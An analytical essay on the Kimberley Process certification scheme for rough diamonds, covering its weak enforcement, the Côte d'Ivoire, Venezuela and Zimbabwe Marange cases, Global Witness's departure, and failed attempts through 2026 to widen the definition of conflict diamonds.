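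It proves only that somebody filled in the form. The World Diamond Council keeps the registration data but not the answers, so it cannot check them later. The revised sentence also sounds more certain than the old one, because it no longer mentions that the guarantee may rest on what a supplier wrote. Firms do have to do more under the new version, and a small dealer who works through the questionnaire may learn about duties that the old sentence left out. Members of the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry standards body, qualify automatically. They undergo third-party audits, though each member chooses its auditor from an approved list and pays for the audit. All other companies certify themselves, and in 2024 the World Diamond Council was still urging companies to adopt the system.

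### Governments that inspect one another

The scheme's monitoring began as a compromise. In 2003 South Africa, which then held the chair, proposed sending independent missions to every country every three years. JCK reported that participants accepted a watered-down version, with visits to countries that volunteered. In JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*, Alex Yearsley of Global Witness calls the result less than the group had wanted but a step in the right direction. Supporters expected any country under suspicion to volunteer to clear its name.

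Congo-Brazzaville was among the first to volunteer. In July 2004 the Kimberley Process chair expelled it because it could not explain why its exports far exceeded its known production and imports. In 2006, after UN investigators reported that Ghana had certified conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, the participants gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls and required outside experts to oversee its exports in the meantime.

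Peer review now has two parts, according to *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, which Benson wrote on behalf of the World Diamond Council. Each participant files an annual report, which a working group compares with the trade statistics. Teams of about five people from governments, industry and civil society also visit each participant, usually for less than a week, and should return within five years. If there are credible signs of serious violations, the chair can propose a special mission. The core document requires the suspected country's consent to the mission, its size and its terms, and provides no money for it.

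The schedule looks optimistic. At the New Delhi meeting that ended in December 2026, the working group reported completing six visit reports that year, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). At that rate, covering all 60 participants would take ten years, although 2026 may not be typical. Compliance with annual reporting was better, with 54 reports for 2025.

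The findings rarely go beyond the other members. The core document asks everyone to keep compliance matters strictly confidential, and Benson writes that a team's recommendations almost never become public unless a meeting's final communiqué includes them. He argues that confidentiality allows frank discussion, and that the aim is to fix problems rather than shame anyone. Officials probably do admit more in private. But buyers, journalists and legislators usually cannot find out what a team recommended or whether the country followed the advice, so countries that ignore it face little outside pressure.

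### An embargo that smugglers survived

The ban on Central African diamonds was a fairly direct test of the scheme, because armed rebels were profiting from the stones. UN experts estimated that smugglers took 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country between May 2013 and October 2014. Mining Weekly's *Central African Republic new ‘blood diamonds’ hub* reported that Belgian authorities seized some stones that had apparently travelled through the Democratic Republic of Congo and Dubai. Both Congo and the United Arab Emirates take part in the scheme, so if the stones did take that route, they got past two participants before a third stopped them.

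IPIS (2022), a research institute in Antwerp, cites an estimate that smugglers were already taking 25 to 40 per cent of the country's diamonds before the war. The ban seems to have made smuggling much worse. From 2016 the Kimberley Process let some areas export again if the government controlled them and rebels stayed out. LandLinks, a website on land and natural resources set up by the US aid agency, reports legal exports of only 11,526 carats in 2018. The US Geological Survey had estimated that the approved areas alone produced 164,000 carats in 2017. If that estimate is roughly right, more than nine tenths of the diamonds eligible for legal export were not exported legally.

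The controls themselves were probably one reason. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* reports traders' complaints that the checks delayed exports and made steady financing hard to get. Buyers also paid diggers less because of the stones' reputation, and many diggers moved to gold, which was not under sanctions and increasingly funded armed groups. IPIS concludes that the embargo failed to stop smuggling or the financing of conflict. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but a lower price for smuggled diamonds also means less money for whoever controls the mine, and nobody knows how much rebels would have earned from open sales.

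The Kimberley Process lifted the rest of the embargo in November 2024, at a meeting in Dubai. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) had found that armed groups still caused trouble in areas proposed for reopening, though not systematically. IPIS, a member of the civil society coalition that observes the scheme, argues that the decision amounts to declaring that conflict diamonds no longer exist.

### How much the "below 1 per cent" claim tells us

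The scheme's supporters often point out that conflict diamonds now make up less than 1 per cent of the trade. The Kimberley Process was already using this figure in 2013, when *Central African Republic banned from international diamonds trade* repeated it. The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, which campaigners estimated at about 15 per cent for the 1990s, while the industry preferred about 4 per cent. Both estimates are uncertain because people in the conflict diamond trade had strong reasons to hide it.

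Peace probably caused most of the fall. Sierra Leone's war officially ended in January 2002. Angolan soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, the following month, and UNITA signed a ceasefire in April. Both wars that had inspired the scheme were therefore over when it took effect in January 2003. Earlier diamond controls may have helped end them by cutting the rebels' income, but that credit belongs mainly to the UN sanctions and the campaign of 1998 to 2002.

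The 1 per cent threshold is also easy to meet, even if a whole country's diamonds pay for a war. Suppose that all 365,917 carats the Central African Republic produced in 2012 had funded a rebel army. They would equal about 0.35 per cent by weight of the rough diamonds India imported in 2025. At the UN experts' valuation of roughly $170 a carat, they would equal about 0.6 per cent by value of those imports, which cost $11 billion. Their share of world trade would be smaller still.

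The definition of conflict diamonds lowers the figure further because it covers only diamonds that fund rebel movements. It excludes the diamonds that soldiers in Zimbabwe seized. It also excludes those traded by Wagner, a Russian mercenary force that fought on the Central African government's side and took part in the diamond trade there. The figure therefore measures how little diamond money goes to rebels, which is a real achievement if it lasts, but not how much violence the trade still funds.

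The better evidence for the scheme is its reach, its legal force and its shared statistics. By 2006 its participants accounted for about 99.8 per cent of the world's rough diamond production and had written its rules into national law, with penalties. The statistics exposed Congo-Brazzaville and also revealed an embarrassing gap in the United States' figures. The country mines almost no diamonds, yet in 2003 it reported exporting nearly 3 million carats more than it imported. Officials traced much of the gap to recording errors and had cut it to under 300,000 carats by 2005.

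Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports rose from $1.2 million in 1999 to $26 million in 2001, after the government introduced a certificate of origin with American help. They passed $140 million in 2005. GAO reports that American and Sierra Leonean officials took the increase as a sign that more diamonds were leaving legally. Peace must explain part of it, because people can mine more when they can work safely. But the first jump came before the war ended and before the Kimberley Process began, which suggests that certificates can draw stones into the legal trade when a government has the money and staff to support them.

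In 2006 the scheme had no permanent staff, and whichever country held the chair had to provide people to run it. It now has a secretariat in offices provided by Botswana, and the New Delhi meeting approved a budget for 2027 and a way to fund it through 2029. The meeting's other two decisions concerned the leadership, so it did not replace the paper certificate with a digital one. A digital certificate would probably make forgeries like those in Cameroon's name easier to catch. It would not help with the stones from across the Bombe River, because the trader would still declare their origin.

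## Rule-breaking that went unpunished and the departure of Global Witness

The Kimberley Process expelled Congo-Brazzaville in 2004, showing that its participating governments could punish one of their own. When Global Witness resigned as an observer on 5 December 2011, it named three cases that they had failed to handle properly: conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela, and corruption and violence in Zimbabwe. A charge of capture depends partly on whether governments or the industry let each offender off.

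### Rebel diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire

A failed coup in September 2002 started a civil war in Côte d'Ivoire. The rebels, known as the Forces Nouvelles, took the north of the country and its diamond fields. The government banned all diamond sales that November, but mining continued. According to BICC's *Conflict diamonds and peace process in Côte d'Ivoire*, a 2008 briefing from a German peace research institute, the scheme's chair and monitoring group received their first warnings in mid-2004. The participants did not call for "all possible efforts" to keep the stones out of the legal trade until late 2005. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo a month later.

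These were conflict diamonds on even the narrowest reading of the definition, because rebels controlled the mines and taxed the trade. A Kimberley mission estimated in 2006 that the field at Séguéla produced stones worth between $9 million and $23.5 million a year. BICC's interviewees believed local rebel leaders took 30 to 50 per cent of the revenue.

Smugglers carried Ivorian diamonds into neighbouring countries. Some of the buyers came from Mali, and *Ivorian Diamond Trade Goes on Despite Ban* (Aboa, 2006) reported that the Kimberley Process could not act against Mali because it did not take part in the scheme. Ghana, which did take part, had certified Ivorian diamonds as its own. Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada warned that weak controls in one place could "make a mockery of the entire system", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Diamonds go underground* (2006).

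The participants then gave Ghana a deadline, placed it under outside supervision and threatened to suspend it, but the smuggling continued. DCLA's *U.N. Security Council lifts ban on Ivory Coast diamond exports* (2014) reports that UN experts still valued the illicit trade at $12 million to $23 million a year in 2014, compared with total production of around $25 million before the embargo. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that smugglers kept most of the business. The Security Council lifted the embargo that April, after the Kimberley Process had found that Ivory Coast met its minimum requirements.

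The scheme failed at enforcement, which was slow and had few penalties. In *Illicit Diamond Flows* (2007), Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness complained that governments had put off acting until the Security Council and the press took up the case. They also wanted a temporary suspension that governments could impose quickly, because the scheme had nothing between expulsion and inaction. This criticism seems fair, although the UN did no better. Its peacekeeping mission surveyed the mines from the air every month, but the digging continued.

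### Venezuela suspends itself

Venezuela was a founding participant, but it sent no statistics after the first quarter of 2005 and no annual reports. For two years the scheme's committees sent letters, e-mails and diplomatic messages to Caracas, without result. Partnership Africa Canada estimated that the country mined about 150,000 carats a year, although it had officially exported only 33,000 carats in four years, according to International Mining's *Venezuela accused of weakening efforts to control conflict diamonds* (2008). Venezuelan officials came to two meetings in 2007, denied the charges and agreed to a review visit in early 2008, but the visit did not take place.

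Venezuela had broken the Kimberley Process rules that require members to report and to control exports. Nobody claimed that its diamonds were funding a rebellion, but the rules exist because a country that lets any smuggled stone through can also let conflict diamonds through. In June 2008 the NGOs demanded Venezuela's expulsion. Weeks later, at a meeting in New Delhi, it suspended itself for two years.

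Venezuela's departure relieved the diamond trade. Rapaport's *Venezuela's Defection* explains that it spared the scheme a complicated expulsion and much bad publicity, and the president of the World Jewellery Confederation called the move "clever and commendable". The World Federation of Diamond Bourses told its members not to deal in Venezuelan stones. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness asked who would monitor the diamonds that people in Venezuela were still mining.

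Suspension did Venezuela little harm, because it had reported no legal exports since January 2005. The suspension was meant to last two years but lasted eight. In 2013 the participants accepted that unforeseen circumstances had kept Venezuela from meeting an earlier commitment, and in November 2016 they unanimously readmitted it. Gupta (2016), in *Venezuela rejoins global anti-'blood diamonds' group*, reports that Venezuela promised to start issuing export certificates again. This is the clearest failure to punish of the three cases, because nobody disputed the substance of the breaches and the governments had the power to expel Venezuela.

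### The killings at Marange

Prospectors found diamonds at Marange in eastern Zimbabwe in June 2006, and thousands of people came to dig. In late 2008 the army seized the fields. Human Rights Watch (2009) concluded that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. The soldiers then forced villagers, including children, to dig for them under armed guard, and two women described eleven-hour days without a break. In June 2009 Zimbabwe's deputy mining minister told a Kimberley meeting in Namibia that the security forces had killed nobody, the Mail & Guardian reported.

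Marange stones fell outside the definition of conflict diamonds, but the rules also required Zimbabwe to control its mines and record where its diamonds came from. Human Rights Watch found that Zimbabwe's central bank had been buying stones from unlicensed miners and smugglers were taking others abroad. The governments therefore had grounds to act even if they thought the killings were not their concern.

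Bernhard Esau of Namibia, who chaired the Kimberley Process in 2009, said that it "is not a human rights organization", according to Rapaport's *Ian Smillie Urges Action on Human Rights Issues*. Smillie, who had helped design the scheme, answered by reading from its preamble, which mentions gross human rights violations in wars over diamonds. Esau also argued that suspending Zimbabwe would make matters worse without keeping its diamonds out of the trade. Smuggling grew under the later ban on Central African diamonds, which gives his argument some support. But Zimbabwe's government wanted legal sales, so the threat of losing them gave other governments some influence over it.

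In April 2009, before the governments acted, the World Federation of Diamond Bourses called on its members not to trade in Marange diamonds, citing smuggling and human rights violations.

A Kimberley review mission visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. According to Human Rights Watch, it documented extensive smuggling and violence by police and soldiers, and recommended suspending Zimbabwe and withdrawing the army immediately. Kimberley participants met in Swakopmund, Namibia, that November but could not agree on suspension. Sources told JCK that Zimbabwe's neighbours had blocked it (*Kimberley Process Decision on Zimbabwe Stirs Controversy*).

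The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* of 5 November instead adopted a joint work plan. It found "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and required an outside monitor, acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the scheme, to examine and certify every Marange shipment before export. Zimbabwe would also pay for more security, license small miners and let a forensic auditor reconcile its stocks with its sales. The army would leave in phases, "as investors take occupation", with no final date. The plan did restrict trade, but it left much of the timing to Zimbabwe's government, whose soldiers held the fields.

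### The monitor and his informant

The monitor was Abbey Chikane, a South African businessman who had been the scheme's first chair. After a visit in March 2010, he reported that the army had left a small section of Marange to two companies, Mbada and Canadile, which did not yet meet the scheme's standards. In June he reported that Zimbabwe now met the basic requirements. He recommended certifying the diamonds and letting the army withdraw slowly to avoid chaos.

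Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* (2010) disputed this. The group interviewed more than thirty people, and a local leader told its researchers that over 95 per cent of the fields remained under military control. Witnesses described soldiers who beat villagers, made them dig without pay and sold the diamonds to smugglers. Security forces kept the researchers out of Marange itself, so they could not confirm how much land the army held. Chikane had entered Marange, but the Zimbabwean government organised his visits.

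Farai Maguwu ran a Zimbabwean research group that belonged to the scheme's civil society coalition. On 25 May 2010 he met Chikane at a hotel and briefed him on abuses and smuggling. Two days later police and intelligence officers raided Maguwu's office. They beat and detained his relatives, and he gave himself up on 3 June to protect them. His lawyers said the police planned to charge him with publishing falsehoods to the monitor. Chikane said a security official had opened his bag and copied his e-mails. Human Rights Watch noted that, as of 11 June, neither Chikane nor the European Union official who led the monitoring group had publicly defended Maguwu.

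An inspection system that depends on local informants cannot work for long if they can go to jail for talking to the inspector. This problem was more basic than any disagreement about how many soldiers had left.

### From deadlock to exports

Meetings in Tel Aviv in June 2010 and Jerusalem that November ended without agreement on Marange. On 23 June 2011, at a meeting in Kinshasa, the new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that two mines could export anyway. JCK reported that the United States, Canada and the European Union had objected. The US State Department insisted that the matter was still open. Nearly everyone accepted in principle that the two mines could export, but they disagreed over safeguards, including protection for local people who reported abuses.

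The NGOs walked out. In a statement, their Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011) expressed a vote of no confidence and complained that members had sat silent while Zimbabwe's minister insulted others in the room. Human Rights Watch (2011) reports that the World Diamond Council told its members to avoid Marange stones until the governments reached consensus.

The NGOs boycotted the next meeting, also in Kinshasa. There, on 1 November 2011, the governments approved immediate exports by Mbada and another company, Marange Resources. Other mines could follow once a monitoring team had checked them. The European Union had proposed the deal, and the World Diamond Council also thanked the United States for its part in the negotiations. The council called the outcome "a real milestone" in a release carried by Core Sector Communique's *World Diamond Council welcomes agreement in Kinshasa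 enabling export of rough diamonds* (2011). The two named monitors were Chikane and Mark Van Bockstael, who chaired the council's own technical committee.

As safeguards, the deal required the companies to share production data with the monitors, preserved local NGOs' access to the fields, and set its terms to lapse or come up for renewal in 2012. But the coalition argued, in a statement published by Global Witness, that exports no longer depended on whether Zimbabwe kept its promises under the work plan. Local NGOs had also lost their official role as the scheme's reporting partner, a status meant to protect them from arrest, and nobody had explained what would happen to the stockpile from the worst months of violence. On 17 November the monitors approved a third company, Anjin, a Chinese-Zimbabwean venture in which army officers allegedly held senior posts.

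Marange is clearer evidence that the industry accommodated a weak decision than that it caused one. The industry wanted a settlement and praised the one it got, and a man from its trade body then helped decide which mines passed, which was a conflict of interest. But the industry had told dealers to avoid Marange stones in both 2009 and June 2011, and it was governments that refused to suspend Zimbabwe and later let the exports resume.

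### Two complaints, against governments and against the trade

Global Witness left about a month after the November decision. In *Global Witness Quits Kimberley Process in Protest at "Diamond Laundering"* (Ford, 2011), senior campaigner Annie Dunnebacke said that Zimbabwe was the catalyst but by no means the only reason, and that the group would put its resources into something more likely to work.

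Global Witness complained that governments would not hold one another to account and had refused for years to fix known flaws. Charmian Gooch wrote that approving diamonds from Marange had turned a scheme for preventing conflict into a "cynical corporate accreditation scheme". Global Witness also feared that the diamonds would pay for violence in Zimbabwe's next election, and wanted every mining contract in Marange cancelled and put out to tender again.

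Gooch made a different charge against the industry in a longer statement, reproduced with AFP's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). When governments set up the Kimberley Process, Gooch said, the trade avoided regulation by promising to control its own supply chain, but nine years later its system of warranties still had no independent verification. Global Witness therefore wanted companies to follow international standards for mineral supply chains, including independent third-party audits and regular public disclosure, and governments to write those standards into law. The statement did not specify who should choose or pay the auditors, although an audit's independence depends heavily on that.

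The consensus rule excuses the industry less than it excuses governments. Governments had to agree before the scheme could suspend Zimbabwe, but De Beers or any large jeweller could have hired an outside auditor and published the results without anyone's permission. The industry did ask for more oversight, which is a partial defence. In November 2006 the chair of the World Diamond Council asked governments to check that companies' external auditors were properly verifying the warranties. A year later, Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness knew of no government that had done so.

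Chaim Even-Zohar, a diamond industry analyst, offered the scheme's best legal defence in Deutsche Welle's *Protest against blood diamonds* (2011). He said the scheme was keeping to its mandate, which covered only diamonds that fund rebels. Alan Martin of Partnership Africa Canada replied that wars had changed, and that state forces now committed this kind of violence. Even-Zohar's defence works fairly well for the killings in Zimbabwe but not for Côte d'Ivoire, where the money did go to rebels, or for Venezuela, which ignored duties that the scheme's text plainly imposed.

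### Others who left, and reasons to stay

Ian Smillie had resigned in May 2009, before the decisions on Marange. In a farewell letter quoted in *PAC'S Smillie Casts Final "No Confidence" Vote in KP and Goes Home* (Even-Zohar, 2009), he wrote that he could no longer contribute to "a pretense that failure is success". He complained that governments dealt with problems only once they became media scandals, and that a small group of governments could thwart the rest. Yet he still thought the scheme was needed, telling The Independent in *The return of blood diamonds* that if it collapsed, rebel armies would have no trouble finding buyers.

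After Global Witness resigned, Smillie called its critique 99 per cent accurate. He objected only to the word "outdated", because he thought the scheme was ineffective but its purpose was as important as ever. He criticised the trade more bluntly than he had in 2009, writing that the World Diamond Council had for years been "too quick to make a deal" and that industry had given the NGOs' reforms little or only lukewarm support, though he credited some industry leaders with trying. Smillie had sat in the meetings, but his frustration may have made him less fair to the other participants.

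The council regretted the departure of Global Witness and insisted that the scheme was effective. Its president, Eli Izhakoff, conceded that the system was imperfect but told AFP that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". This is true of committee work, since an absent observer cannot question a delegate or join a review visit, but exposing abuses depends less on membership. Global Witness had forced the original negotiations from outside, before there was a scheme to join.

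Partnership Africa Canada stayed in 2011 because a review of the scheme's definitions was due, and Martin called the following year "do or die". The group, renamed IMPACT, left in December 2017 at the end of another round of reform talks. IMPACT's *Non-Profit Announces Departure from Conflict Diamonds Certification Scheme* (2017) gives much the same reasons as Global Witness had, with more stress on weak national controls and the false confidence that certificates gave buyers. It also reports personal attacks on civil society members. Ahmed Bin Sulayem, the Emirati businessman who chaired the scheme in 2016, when NGOs boycotted it, welcomed the departure. He said in Arab News' *World diamond industry faces shakeup as NGO quits* that the group had crowded out other voices and that African organisations could now be heard.

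He had his own reasons to be glad, but he was right that NGOs in Africa and NGOs in London or Ottawa face different choices. A campaigner in London can resign and keep publishing, while for a group in Zimbabwe, membership could mean a right to enter the diamond fields and some hope that foreign diplomats would notice an arrest. Maguwu's experience suggests that membership gave little protection, but a Zimbabwean group might reasonably prefer that to none.

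### How a watchdog lends credibility, and what its exit changed

Someone buying a diamond cannot inspect the mine or read a confidential review. But she may have heard that the people who exposed blood diamonds attend the scheme's meetings, and assume they would leave if it were a sham. Their presence can reassure her even if they object at every meeting.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the scheme is sound. She expects the watchdog to stay in a sound scheme 95 per cent of the time, and in an unsound one 40 per cent of the time, because it may hope for reform. If it stays, her confidence rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.2), or about 70 per cent. If it leaves, her confidence falls to about 8 per cent. But if she learns that the watchdog would stay in an unsound scheme 90 per cent of the time, her confidence barely moves from 50 per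 cent when it stays, which is why a watchdog that never leaves eventually adds no credibility to the scheme.

Global Witness had roughly this worry in June 2011, when it said that the gap between the scheme's image and its achievements made active participation hard to justify. *Global Witness Founding Director's statement on NGO Coalition walk-out from Kimberley Process* (Gooch, 2011) expresses the fear of "window dressing" for a complacent industry. But leaving addresses that fear only if customers hear about the departure, and most people buying a ring probably never did.

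The standards did not change as the departing groups wanted. Another three-year reform cycle ended in 2025 without changing the definition of conflict diamonds, and the industry's revised warranties still let most firms certify themselves. Blaming the exits for this would be unfair, since Partnership Africa Canada stayed six more years and did not get the reforms either.

Governments did not need the NGOs' approval to belong to the scheme. According to the Kimberley Process, it had 50 participants when Global Witness left and 60 by November 2024, when Uzbekistan joined. There seems to be no good evidence that the departure affected diamond sales, and the evidence on public trust is little better. IMPACT's director, Joanne Lebert, told Sanderson (2018), in *'Blood diamond' agreement fails consumers, says NGO*, that the public still wrongly believed the problem was solved. This is one critic's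 impression, not a survey, but if she was right, Global Witness's absence had done little harm to the certificate's reputation in six years.

The governments acted quickly against the Central African Republic in 2013. The criticism of 2011 may have made them more willing to act, but the case was also easy because rebels were in the capital and the definition had been written for that situation. Zimbabwe, by contrast, had a recognised government and neighbours willing to defend it.

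IMPACT's departure left only one international NGO in the scheme. Most of the remaining civil society observers came from diamond-mining countries. They knew the diggers and the smuggling routes better than anyone in a London office, but the governments they reported on could retaliate against them.

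## Who blocked reform of the diamond scheme

After IMPACT left, the remaining civil society groups kept asking for a wider definition of conflict diamonds, and by then the World Diamond Council was asking for one too. Governments have discussed the change since 2012 but had still not made it by the end of 2026. Governments vetoed the new definition, which the industry could not have done because it has no vote. By 2025, two groups of governments were blocking each other.

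### How one objection keeps the old text

The definition changes only if no participant objects, so any government that prefers the existing text to a proposed replacement can block the change. Reform can therefore fail even when almost everybody wants some kind of reform.

Suppose there are three options: keep the 2002 definition, extend it to violence by militias, mercenaries and other non-state groups, or extend it to state forces as well as those groups. A government that worries about scrutiny of its own army might prefer the second option and like the third least. A government whose enemy pays for a war with diamonds might prefer the third and like the second least, because an updated definition that exempts armies would give the enemy's diamonds new legitimacy. Each government would rather keep the 2002 definition than accept the other's first choice, so that definition stays in place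 even though neither likes it best.

The founders of the 2003 scheme conceived it as a temporary compromise to be improved over time, according to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a joint statement with IMPACT and other groups. Consensus works better when inaction hurts every participant. In November 2025 the participants could not agree on a chair for 2026. Israel had blocked Qatar, Zimbabwe had withdrawn its offer, and South Africa objected to another year under the United Arab Emirates. But no participant gained from leaving the post empty, and India became chair on 1 January.

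There is a reasonable case for the consensus rule. The scheme works through national laws, so a government that loses a vote can stop applying them. The European Union estimates that Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds. If Russia left after losing a vote, the scheme would lose one of its main strengths, its coverage of nearly all rough diamonds.

### The attempts of 2012 to 2022

The United States chaired the Kimberley Process in 2012 and proposed extending the definition of conflict diamonds beyond rebel movements to other armed violence connected with diamonds. The participants did not adopt the proposal. Discussion of reform continued under South Africa, whose minerals minister, Susan Shabangu, asked members to consider the proposals at a meeting in June 2013. She said in the same speech that 99 per cent of traded diamonds were already conflict free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process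 reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*, 2013), and a government that believes this has little reason to revise the founding text.

The industry's position was much clearer by 2018. At that year's plenary, the scheme's annual decision-making meeting, the World Diamond Council joined the civil society coalition and Canada in proposing a wider definition of conflict diamonds. According to the coalition's statement, published by IPIS, the proposal covered systematic and widespread violence, forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, violations of the laws of war, and illicit financing of private and public security forces. Some governments spent hours disputing whether to discuss these subjects at all. The plenary eventually acknowledged only that proposals had been made.

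A three-year reform cycle ended in New Delhi in November 2019. Stephane Fischler, then president of the World Diamond Council, told governments that the future of reform depended on them alone. The council wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include the most severe violence by rebels, criminals, or private or state-run security forces, according to Mining Weekly's *If stronger scope is not agreed at KP meeting, reform has 'failed'*. The governments agreed only on minor changes. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition called the scheme "a government-dominated body that fails to transcend national interests".

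In 2018 and 2019, the trade body and its critics wanted broadly the same reform, and governments blocked it. The trade body and its critics both had an interest in blaming governments, but their accounts agree with each other and are consistent with the scheme's rules.

In 2022 the council's next president, Edward Asscher, told delegates in Botswana that failing to agree on a new definition was "not an option". Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February changed which governments objected.

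### Dubai, November 2025

The African Diamond Producers Association, an organisation of diamond-producing states, offered new wording in May 2025. The World Diamond Council called it a breakthrough, but the civil society coalition disagreed. In a statement carried in Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the "Breakthrough"*, the coalition argued that a definition would be "little more than symbolism" if governments could not even name the main perpetrators: government forces, private security companies and mercenaries.

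The package that reached the November plenary in Dubai went further than that criticism suggests. According to the council's description in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025), it covered violence by militias, mercenaries, organised crime, private military or security firms and anyone else acting outside the state. It extended the acts covered to armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence, and it recognised mining communities as people the scheme should protect. The text therefore included two of the coalition's three groups of perpetrators but left out government forces.

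Ministers met to discuss a new definition of conflict diamonds, for the first time since adopting the scheme at Interlaken in 2002. Bin Sulayem (2025), in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, counted 30 participants in favour and said that only four at the ministerial meeting had been unwilling to support the change. According to Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025), the African producers' association listed six objectors at the plenary: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, which had opened the debate in 2012, did not attend in person or by video.

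These six wanted the definition to cover state forces. African governments replied that such wording would infringe their sovereignty and politicise the scheme. In a statement in EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the European Union regretted that the meeting had been prevented from discussing how Russian diamonds fund the war against Ukraine. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) that the EU would never accept a new definition while the scheme certified Russian stones as conflict free. He called the attempt "a lost cause" from the outset.

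Bin Sulayem and the World Diamond Council blamed the small minority. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition disagreed, saying in its closing remarks, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), that "vetoes came from all sides". Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told IDEX Online (*Sunk*, 2025) that African countries, Russia and their allies did not want state forces included. The coalition's account is fairer. The Western governments looked like the blockers because only the African text was close to adoption. If the Western text had come that close, African governments and Russia would have had to block it.

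The 30 supporters were half of the scheme's 60 participants, though far fewer than 30 actively objected. Ian Smillie's old proposal to hold a vote when participants can't agree might have broken the deadlock in Dubai. But it would probably have produced the narrower definition, with government soldiers still exempt.

### Russian diamonds outside the scheme

The Western governments could refuse because they already had another way to act against Russia. The G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, agreed in December 2023 to restrict imports of Russian diamonds, and the European Union banned them from January 2024. Indirect imports were harder to restrict because customs law generally treats a cut diamond as a product of the country that cut it, so a Russian stone polished in India could enter as an Indian one. From March 2024 the restrictions also covered Russian stones of one carat or more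 that had been cut elsewhere, and that September the threshold fell to half a carat.

It was hard to prove where a diamond came from, because a Kimberley certificate does not follow a stone once it is cut. American importers had to self-certify in writing that their diamonds were not Russian. The EU planned to require evidence tracing each stone to its origin, but postponed the requirement from September 2024 to March 2025 and then to January 2026.

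The sanctions on Russian diamonds bind importers in the countries that adopted them, and Russia cannot veto them. The Kimberley Process still certifies Russian diamonds, so a parcel can have a valid certificate and be illegal to import into Antwerp. The sanctions also made it harder to reach a compromise within the scheme. African producers accused the EU of bypassing the Kimberley Process with its own rules, and the civil society coalition suspected the Emirati chair of using the office to counter the G7's work on tracing diamonds.

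### New Delhi and the "two words"

Feriel Zerouki, who was president of the World Diamond Council at the Dubai meeting, expected the definition to wait until the next reform cycle, which starts in 2028. Her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, did not want to wait. When the 2026 plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November, he told delegates, "We need a decision on two words." IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports the appeal but does not identify the words. He probably meant "state actors", because Bamenjo had called the inclusion of state forces the only point of contention in Dubai, but he may have meant "conflict diamond", the term that needed defining.

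The plenary ended on 4 December without a decision on either. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that VanderLinden did not say which governments blocked agreement. The council will ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the definition again. Participants also did not agree on how to distinguish natural diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, which the council wants everyone to call synthetic.

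They did adopt four administrative decisions, according to IANS. Two covered the secretariat's budget and funding. A third provided for continuity of leadership when there is no vice-chair, and the fourth chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. None of the four requires a government to control its diamonds better.

VanderLinden had also asked for a final communiqué, but the plenary ended without one, as in Dubai. Outsiders therefore lost their main chance to learn what the review teams had recommended.

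The civil society coalition said that participants could not agree "whether to even acknowledge concerns" about diamonds financing Russia's war. It also raised concerns about excessive force against small-scale miners and armed conflicts involving the scheme's own members. It argued that the scheme should deal with any case in which diamond revenue helps pay for armed conflict. That is a much broader mandate than governments accepted in 2002, and nothing in New Delhi suggested that they were moving towards it.

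### Why the industry wanted a wider definition

Competition from laboratory-grown diamonds is a better explanation than Russia's invasion for why the industry first asked for reform, because the joint proposal came more than three years before the invasion. Sellers of these diamonds advertise that no mine, army or digger is involved. In 2018, the civil society coalition warned producing countries that natural diamonds would lose their market to laboratory-grown ones if the scheme ignored human rights.

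The council's presidents have since said much the same. Asscher (2021) warned that young consumers might reject diamonds as "a non-essential luxury item associated with violence and suffering". He also feared that the trade would split, with established companies able to satisfy demanding customers and everyone else shut out. Asscher (2022) cited avoiding this "two-tier diamond industry" as a reason to widen the definition.

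Competition from laboratory-grown diamonds has grown since then. In March and April 2026 they made up slightly more than half of India's diamond exports by volume, according to figures from the analyst Edahn Golan in Rough & Polished's *WDC president calls for protection of natural diamonds* (2026). VanderLinden was frank about the motive at a meeting in Mumbai that May. According to JCK's *WDC President*, he said "We are not here to solve global conflict" and that the purpose was to support confidence in natural diamonds.

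The same interest in reputation brought De Beers into the negotiations in 2000. In 2002 a definition limited to rebels was enough to protect sales, because the scandal was about rebels. Customers later came to expect more, and laboratory-grown stones gave them an alternative, so the industry began to favour a stricter definition for the same purpose. Farai Maguwu, the Zimbabwean who had briefed the Marange monitor, is now the coalition's vice-coordinator. After the Mumbai meeting, he complained in IDEX Online that the natural diamond industry blames laboratory-grown stones and overlooks its own persistent problems. His complaint has merit, because a better definition improves the certificate's image immediately but improves conditions at the mines only if somebody enforces it.

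### How strong the industry's text was

The council's demands weakened between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 it wanted violence by state security forces included. In Dubai it defended a package limited to non-state actors and complained that the objectors wanted the scheme to reach into "sovereign decisions and State actions". Reports of its position are not fully consistent. *WDC president calls for decision to be made on modernised definition* (Parker, 2025) still listed violence by state forces among the council's proposals as the plenary opened, but the council's own description of the package when the plenary ended left it out.

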